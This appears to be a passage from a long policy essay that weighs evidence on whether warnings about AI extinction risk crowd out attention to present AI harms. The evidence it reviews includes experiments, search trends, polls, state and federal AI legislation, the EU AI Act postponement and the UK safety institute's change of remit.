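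People concerned with superintelligence and people concerned with present harms can cooperate more easily because some frontier systems already cause harm. The same developer may face lawsuits over a suicidal user and an escaped agent, and in both cases a court may want to know what the company knew and which safeguards it removed. A legal duty to keep good records would help both sets of plaintiffs. A pause on training larger models might also please people who oppose new data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction.

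### Where they conflict

The hardest conflict is probably over whether to release model weights openly. Someone who fears that a model could help make a biological weapon has good reason to want its weights kept secret, while someone who fears the power of a few large companies has good reason to want them public. But not everyone concerned about present harms wants open weights, because anyone can use an open image model to make sexual deepfakes.

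Privacy creates another conflict. To catch a user who is planning a cyberattack, a company may have to monitor many innocent conversations, and loss of privacy is itself a present harm. Strict limits on what the company may store would protect innocent users but could keep it from noticing a dangerous pattern of requests.

The most ordinary version of the problem is how research funders divide a limited budget. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about current systems but look useless to someone worried about a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. A foundation with $10 million could start with projects that serve both purposes, such as tools that explain why a model made a decision. A rejected job applicant could use the explanation in court, and a safety team could use it to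 look for deception. Once the foundation runs out of such projects, though, any money it spends on controlling a future superintelligence is money it can't spend on cleaning the data of today's models.

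## What experiments and search data show about public concern

Public concern is the easiest part of the distraction argument to test. Researchers can show people warnings about extinction and then ask whether they still worry about biased or deceptive AI. The largest test of this kind found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, although one result suggested a fall.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

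In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, which they describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions before they collected the data.

Participants were split into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, one read five about present harms, and one read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

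Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be answering it with both likelihood and impact in mind, so they added separate questions about each. The likelihood question asked whether something would happen within ten years, and the impact question asked how significant it would be if it did.

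The existential headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Even so, people in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally on a ten-point scale, which is odd, since the end of humanity would surely matter more than biased hiring. The scale may have left too little room to show the difference, or people may have discounted a disaster they did not expect to happen.

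For the distraction argument, what matters is how the existential headlines changed the ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
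| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers who test 69 hypotheses can expect three or four P values below 0.05 by chance, and the adjusted P allows for that. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in Study 1 remains significant after the adjustment. The increases in Study 3 are small enough to be chance, so *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, overstates the results in concluding that existential headlines clearly increase concern about present harms.

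#### The result that points the other way

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The adjusted P value of 0.051 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 by too little to matter. If this were the only study, it would be fair evidence for the distraction argument.

Study 3 asked about impact again, with more people, and found a rise of 0.11. It is possible to work out roughly how precise that estimate is. A P of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so:

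- The standard error is 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146.
- The 95% interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.18 to +0.40.

At the usual level of confidence, Study 3 therefore rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, and any fall of more than about 0.18 points, which is 2% of the scale's range. It does not rule out a fall of 0.1 points.

The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce, though one such gap among so many tests is not surprising. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its ratings did not depend on a single statement, but a simple average of the two estimates is still a slight fall of about 0.16 points.

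#### What five headlines can tell us

The headlines in Study 3 raised fear of catastrophe by only 0.31 points on the ten-point capability scale. If each extra point of fear reduced concern about present harms by a third of a point, that concern would fall by about 0.1 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Someone who reads about extinction every day for a year might lose much more of that concern, or might get used to the subject and lose none.

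Critics fear that stories about extinction replace stories about bias, but the control group read nothing, so a comparison with that group does not quite test their concern. A closer test would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the published chart suggests that existential headlines raised concern about present harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If so, replacing one story with the other would do little to reduce public concern, but the article reports no formal test of that difference.

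Ratings also don't make people choose between risks, since anyone can give a high score to everything. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some questions that come closer to a trade-off. Participants ranked the risks, rated the importance of other social issues, and were asked to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 also measured support for AI policies. A drop in the ranking of bias, or fewer signatures, would be better evidence of distraction than a lower rating. The article lists these outcomes, but its main text reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

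All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, but people who take paid surveys online may know more about AI than the general public does.

Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. This cautious wording fits the data better than the article's title does. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

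Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since the warnings of September 2026. It would be worth repeating, because a headline about extinction may affect people differently if they have just seen an Anthropic researcher resign over that risk.

### A stronger dose

Attending a talk and discussion can change people's minds far more than reading five headlines. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% after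 the event.

People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was promoting his own argument. Still, a good test of displacement needs a big change in belief like this one. The survey covered the probability of catastrophe, how confident people were in their estimates, and whether preventing catastrophe should be a global priority. It had no questions about present harms, so we can't tell whether people who became frightened cared less about them. Including a few such questions at the next event would help fill the gap.

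### Opinions and action

People can keep worrying about biased software but stop acting on that worry. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed that opinions and actions can differ widely. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about how AI and automation would affect the economy.

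The balanced statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, but statements that were not pessimistic lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Reading about AI could therefore make people want more government action while making them less willing to ask for it. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did.

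These statements were about jobs and working conditions, not extinction, so the experiment does not test the distraction argument. But its results are a good reason not to treat steady concern in a survey as proof that campaigns against present harms have lost nothing.

#### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, which forced them to choose between messages instead of rating each one.

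Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the detailed results, however, it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

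Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsily worded message could lower the whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, where a message about AI as a therapist brought down the average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often. A better-written warning of extinction might also have scored higher.

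If the ranking is right, talk of extinction probably does little to draw people away from campaigning about jobs or children. It could still take up news coverage, because a newspaper can put a story on its front page that moves nobody to act. The test cannot settle the matter because it did not measure whether hearing about extinction made people less willing to act on other issues.

The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and its own aim was to reduce catastrophic risk. It advised campaigning on jobs, children and relationships to win safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also help against catastrophe. This is nearly the reverse of what critics fear, because people worried about extinction would spend their time talking about present harms. The team admitted that such a campaign might stall at shallow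 measures such as age limits on chatbots, though a parent might consider an age limit a perfectly good result.

### Google searches and social-media followers

Erich Grunewald had looked for displacement in real behaviour as early as 2023. The open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came that spring, and Grunewald asked whether they led to fewer searches for present harms and for the people and organisations that work on them. He worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the camp that worries about extinction.

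Simply comparing searches before and after would not be enough, because interest in AI of every kind was growing. Grunewald therefore used a causal model, which in rough terms was:

*H* = *aX* + *bG* + *e*

*H* is search interest in a present harm or its critics, *X* is interest in existential risk, and *G* is interest in AI generally, which affects both *H* and *X*. *e* is everything else that affects *H*. The main quantity of interest is *a*, the effect of *X* on *H*. If *a* is negative, attention to existential risk reduces attention to the present harm.

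For 10 of the 14 topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The table shows the other four and, for comparison, algorithmic bias. Figures are in standard deviations, so a change of 0.3 would move a topic from the 50th percentile of interest to about the 62nd.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Observed change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
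| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The alarm about extinction seems to have drawn attention to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI, and to Bender, one of the sharpest critics of that alarm. Copyright is the strongest case for the view that interest in extinction displaces interest in present harms. Searches for copyright rose a lot, but according to the model they would have risen further if fewer people had been interested in extinction.

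These estimates are reliable only if nothing in *e* also affects *X*, which is hard to believe. When Hinton left Google, reporters wrote about extinction and probably called critics such as Bender for a response. Searches for both would then rise together, although neither caused the other. Timing could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. If a wave of copyright lawsuits happened to begin just as the extinction story faded, the coincidence could look like displacement.

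The method also seems insensitive. Grunewald tested it on people who warn about existential risk, whose names should attract many more searches when the subject is in the news. The estimated effect was only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just called in *Time* for a shutdown of AI development, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. A method that barely detects obvious effects could easily miss a subtle one on algorithmic bias. Grunewald called this evidence weak.

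He also counted followers on Twitter. Critics who focused on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the alarm as before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around that time or soon after. But a public quarrel can draw attention to both sides, and a new follower of Bender may have come for her attacks on talk of extinction rather than to learn about biased software. The counts are therefore better evidence of the critics' audience than of public concern about the harms.

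Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches over a longer period, from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the time of the May 2023 statement but were always rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" then rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation" and even "AI extinction" also increased.

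That pattern suggests that alarm about one danger from AI can make people curious about others. But the evidence is only three lines on a graph, and the teenager's death was a present harm, so the pattern can't show that a scare about extinction would also increase searches about suicide.

### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) measured which dangers of AI the world's news media cover, using a language model to categorize them. Existential risk made up about 3.5% of the total, and complaints about the side effects of AI policy and regulation made up 6.1%.

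With such a small share, stories about existential risk can't have displaced much news coverage of other harms. If editors had replaced every item about existential risk with one about some other harm, coverage of those other harms would have grown by less than 4%. Critics who believe existential risk dominates the news are probably remembering a few prominent stories.

Prominent stories matter, but a count gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a paragraph in the business section. The study also predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his colleague's warning made headlines around the world. For a few weeks, the share must have been much higher than 3.5%.

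### Polls before and after September 2026

Americans were already worried about extinction before Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in May 2023, 61% of respondents thought that AI could threaten humanity (Meyer, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, 2023). In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

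A Politico poll came out about a week after the resignation, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented it as a sign that the public believed the warnings. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the share at 63%, apparently from the same poll.

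The 53% and 63% figures, from a year apart, come from questions that measure different things, since someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may well think it unlikely. They are therefore weak evidence that fear rose. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a safer comparison because the same pollster produced both sets of figures. It reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. Nearly all the growth was on the left, where many of the campaigners against biased and exploitative AI also find their support. If concern about extinction competes with concern about bias and exploitation, liberals are the group in which pollsters should look for a decline in the latter.

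Other polls from that month suggest that people were still worried about ordinary dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were concerned that AI may take jobs, and that they favoured slowing its development but not stopping it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, pointed out that people were nevertheless "much more worried" about others using AI to do harm. The poll also found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, which could address either concern.

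After three weeks of news about extinction, Americans still worried more about what people do with AI than about AI ending humanity. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar ranking of concerns in 2024. This makes it unlikely that the warnings made people forget present dangers, but they may have reduced concern about them by a smaller amount. To detect that, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about fraud, bias and jobs in August and again in late September.

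Voters who tell pollsters they worry about AI don't necessarily make it their top priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A politician who sees that ranking may decide that voters care enough for one AI bill but not for two. Present harms and the risks of the most powerful AI could then compete for attention in a legislature, even though the public can worry about both.

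## What happened to laws, agencies and funding

If attention to superintelligence crowds out action on present harms, the effect should be visible in the laws legislatures pass, the work agencies do and the grants donors make. American states are a good place to start, because together they pass more than a hundred AI laws a year.

### State laws

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 144 AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,208 bills. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts them by what they require and of whom:

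- 67 deal with deepfakes.
- 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI.
- 22 cover only the government's own use of AI.
- 27 require nothing of anyone. A Mississippi law, for example, concerns a task force to study AI.

Only two of the 144 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are aimed at frontier AI. They make up 1.4% of the total and 7% of the laws that put specific duties on companies.

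The proportions are similar for bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies. About 3% concerned frontier models or other large general-purpose models, while nearly 10% concerned employment and nearly 9% health. The count excludes changes to criminal law, so it omits many of the deepfake bills.

State legislators continued to shift their attention towards chatbots in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Of the 2026 laws, fourteen regulate companion chatbots or similar systems, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. The Illinois legislature had passed a frontier AI bill, but it was not yet law. Connecticut had adopted one part of the California model, protection for whistleblowers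 at frontier developers.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has introduced many AI bills and enacted very few. The 3 August version of the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on sexual deepfakes. The tracker's sections on consumer protection and on restrictions on developers and deployers together contain 64 bills. Of these, 13 are mainly about chatbots, 12 about deepfakes or the use of people's likenesses, 5 about fraud and 4 about the dangers of the most powerful models.

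The bills on present harms had also got further than the four on powerful models, none of which had passed either chamber. The Senate had passed a bill that lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had passed a children's online safety package with rules for chatbots. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a bill requiring chatbots to check users' ages had left the Senate Judiciary Committee with no votes against it. There were other bills on powerful models outside the 64, such as Senator Mark Warner's bill to test frontier models before deployment, described in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

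| Count | What it covers | Frontier models | Some present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 144 state laws, 2025 | 2 laws | 67 on deepfakes |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 state bills affecting companies, 2025 | 2.9% | Employment 9.6%, health 8.8%, chatbots 3.8%, privacy 1.7% |
| Brennen | 109 state laws, to 1 July 2026 | 1 narrow law, with Illinois to follow | 14 on chatbots, at least 6 on health insurers |
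| Steptoe | 64 federal bills, to 3 August 2026 | 4 bills | 13 on chatbots, 12 on deepfakes and likenesses, 5 on fraud |

### What the counts leave out

Counting laws gives the same weight to a law that adds one offence to a criminal code and a law that makes the world's richest AI developers publish and follow safety plans. A widely discussed AI law that Texas enacted in 2025 also counts as one law, although legislators had removed many of its duties for private companies before it passed.

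Counts of state AI legislation also depend heavily on what people include. Brennen's centre at New York University found 159 state AI laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) found 27 from 2023 to 2025, because it included only laws that affect private developers and deployers. David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 as evidence that states were going in fifty directions. In response, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) found that only 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

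Counts of federal laws can be even more misleading about how much AI is regulated. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analysed 147 pieces of AI legislation that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Very few of them put concrete requirements on AI systems. Most commission studies, support research or bring people together, and many are sections of defence bills.

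Counts of bills leave out how much time legislators spend on each one. This is their most serious omission for the distraction argument. If a committee spends 60 hours on one frontier bill and 2 hours on each of ten deepfake bills, most of its bills address present harms, but the frontier bill has taken three times as many hours as the other ten combined. Those hours might otherwise have produced a strong law on hiring software.

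So the counts rule out only the crudest version of the argument, that legislators have stopped passing laws on present harms. They also show that laws on deepfakes and chatbots have done well, while laws against biased decisions have done badly.

### The collapse of broad bias laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Other states seemed likely to follow, but none did in 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. Connecticut's Senate passed another only after reducing it mostly to disclosure rules, and it did not become law. In 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its own law. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

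Concern about the burden on industry explains the failure of the bias bills more directly than a shift of attention to frontier AI does. Governors vetoed or derailed the broad bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry, according to Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*. Gluck and colleagues likewise report that industry and free-market groups opposed such laws, warning that they would stifle innovation and make America less competitive. The bills did fail in the same two years in which states passed their first frontier laws, which is also what one would expect if frontier AI were displacing present harms.

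The places where bias bills failed do not fit displacement very well either. The best-known failures were in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut. If frontier bills had used up the time and goodwill that bias bills needed, the failures should have been mainly in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws. California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in the same year that the state passed SB 53, and Illinois has both an AI hiring law and a frontier law.

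The comparison isn't perfect, because legislators in Virginia also read the national news, and a civil-rights group with three lobbyists may have sent one to Sacramento to argue about frontier models. Still, I think most of the broad bias bills would have failed even if nobody had talked about superintelligence. They put duties on thousands of employers, banks and insurers, who had good reason to object, whereas a frontier law regulates only a few companies.

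If another AI issue took attention from bias, it was more likely children's use of chatbots, which is also a present harm, than the risks of the most powerful AI. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (April 2026) described lawmakers as increasingly concerned with children's use of chatbots. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, enacted laws on companion chatbots. By July 2026 six more Democratic-run states and eight Republican-run ones had passed such laws or similar ones, so a legislator looking for an AI bill that both parties would support had an obvious choice.

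### The federal bargain

A deal over frontier AI could also eliminate state laws on present harms through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Companies that operate nationally often want preemption because one rule is easier to follow than fifty. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the view of a technology trade association that wants a consistent national approach, arguing that inconsistent definitions and duties raise costs and create legal uncertainty.

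#### The executive order of December 2025

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order. The order set up a task force to challenge in court any state AI law that was not "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so the order put pressure on states without preempting their laws.

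The administration said it needed the order to keep America competitive, particularly with China, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Governors and legislators from both parties objected. In its complaints about "woke" state laws, the administration named both Colorado's law on biased decisions and New York's RAISE Act, so it opposed rules on present harms as well as rules for the most powerful AI.

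The order may have influenced which present harms the states took up. It said the federal government should leave some subjects to them, including child safety and data centres, and both became popular in 2026. Brennen thinks these subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the exemption may have made them safer choices. By July, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier.

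The threat to broadband money had no clear effect on which states passed AI laws. States that had passed them by July were due an average of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others, which suggests that states with more to lose held back. But California was expected to pass AI laws later in the year, and moving it to the first group reverses the pattern, with averages of $874 million for that group and $780 million for the others.

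#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, the federal government would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave in place state laws on the use or deployment of AI.

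As written, the draft bill left most protections against present harms in place. A state could still punish an employer for using biased software or a person for publishing a deepfake. But Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-made content. Artists use the first to find out whether a company trained on their work, and the second helps people recognise fakes. People concerned with present harms would have lost these protections under a bill whose main safety provisions were about catastrophe.

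The losses could have been larger, because development and use are hard to separate. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, and the only reliable way to do it was to train the model differently, the developer could argue that the law regulated development. A law requiring companies to test their hiring software for bias before selling it would raise the same problem. Judges would have had to decide case by case, and a state might have repealed or weakened a law rather than pay to defend it.

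The bill would also have overridden the state frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

#### A minimum or a ceiling

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. For example, federal law might give developers 15 days to report an incident. If that were a minimum standard, a state could still require a report within 72 hours, and a developer could satisfy both laws by meeting the state's deadline. If it were a ceiling, the state's 72-hour rule would be void. A state with no rule of its own would benefit either way.

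Supporters of a ceiling fear that if the law sets only a minimum, the strictest state will in effect set the rules for the whole country, because training a separate model for each state is impractical. By 2026, OpenAI seemed fairly unconcerned about this. It endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing similar ones, and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set a standard for everyone, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But this works for a company only as long as the large states agree with one another.

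Supporters of a federal minimum fear that a ceiling would stop states from experimenting. CSIS thinks state experiments have worked well, because the harshest frontier bills failed and more moderate ones became law, which gives Congress a model. A three-year ceiling would be long for a technology that changes this quickly, and Congress might extend it when it expired.

#### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

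Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their plan as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports three sponsors from each party. The bill's duties were tougher than those in the state laws. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess them continually, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

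The preemption of state law was much narrower than in June. According to Steptoe, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive transparency duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Because this limit applies only to rules on frontier AI, the bill would leave in place California's laws on training data and AI-made content, and would still allow future state laws on chatbots or hiring.

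Trahan's November revision would let states exceed the federal frontier rules too. Each version thus took less from the states than the one before it:

| Proposal | New frontier duties | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | No laws directly, but lawsuits and a threat to broadband money |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident response, audits | Laws on model development, for three years |
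| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same kinds of duties, outside verifiers, power to suspend models | Power to add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Also covers risks from AI that improves itself | Only rules weaker than the federal minimum |

None of these bills has become law, so nobody has lost a protection through them. The June draft is still the best example so far of how concern about frontier AI could weaken other people's protections. Some Democrats who would never vote for a moratorium alone might accept one that came with serious safety rules, in which case the frontier duties would have helped pass the preemption.

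But members of Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws before they had any frontier duties to offer in exchange. Industry lobbying and competition with China would have remained strong motives for preemption without those duties. Groups worried about catastrophic risk were also among the first to attack the June draft, even though it offered them frontier rules at the expense of other protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its provisions on loss of control but opposed the preemption, partly because existing state laws did more for child safety and consumers.

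### Europe's postponement

The European Union has come closest to the outcome critics fear. Its AI Act contains duties for the most powerful models and for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The duties for powerful models already apply, but the EU postponed those for high-risk uses, which were due to take effect in August 2026.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties would wait until companies had the technical standards they needed to comply, but would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, the latest date would be August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission did not propose a similar delay to the main duties for powerful models.

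A person rejected by biased hiring software has to wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protection, though European anti-discrimination and data-protection laws still apply.

The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late. They explain in detail what a company has to do, for example how to test its data for bias, and without them a small firm might have to guess. The European standards organisations that write them are separate from the Commission office that supervises powerful models, so work on frontier AI can't have delayed them much. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Work on frontier AI is a more plausible cause of that delay, because the same office had spent much of the previous year on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

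The Commission also wanted to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in both the Act's high-risk duties and its duties for general-purpose models, so they were not trying to protect one set of rules at the expense of the other. They got most of what they wanted on the high-risk duties but very little on general-purpose models.

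Part of the reason may be that the duties for general-purpose models took effect a year earlier, and it is easier to postpone a rule that has not started than to suspend one that companies already follow. The number of companies matters too. Only a few developers train models above the EU's threshold, and most had signed the code of practice, while thousands of businesses sell or use high-risk systems and each could complain to its own government.

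Without the chapter on powerful models, the standards would still have been late and the companies would still have lobbied. I expect the delay would have been about the same, or perhaps a few months shorter if the Commission's staff had been free to write the guidance. The law being negotiated weakened protection against one present harm, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments also used the negotiations to press for a ban on another, AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

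### Summits and safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused mainly on catastrophic or existential risks. Four round tables on the first day discussed the dangers of frontier AI. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including democracy, human rights and fairness.

The organisers said they did not mean to belittle bias, misinformation or job losses, and that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with them. This argument has some merit, because a country can regulate its own employers but can do little alone about a dangerous model trained abroad. Environmental policy is divided in a similar way, with international summits on climate change and local rules on litter.

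The British government held the summit because it was worried about frontier AI, and it is unlikely that the ministers would have met to discuss hiring software instead. The government had already decided, in a policy paper of March 2023, to leave most present harms to existing regulators without a new law. That was before alarm about extinction peaked that spring.

Recent international summits offer a rough test of whether concern about catastrophe had been drawing attention away from present harms. If it had, those harms should have received more attention as that concern faded. The next large summits, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026, dropped "safety" from their names. Governments that stopped talking about extinction mostly turned to economic growth. Jobs and sustainability got some space in Paris, but CSIS describes the overall shift as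 one towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of a public body dropping work on a present harm to concentrate on the gravest dangers.

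However, the new remit also covered other present harms. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. The change may have helped victims of fraud. People harmed by biased software lost research rather than legal protection, because the institute never had the power to punish discrimination, and the regulators with that power kept it.

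The change of government in the United States probably mattered more than worry about superintelligence. President Trump had returned to office the month before with plans to cut regulation and a dislike of what his officials considered woke AI, and Britain wanted American investment. A few months later, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

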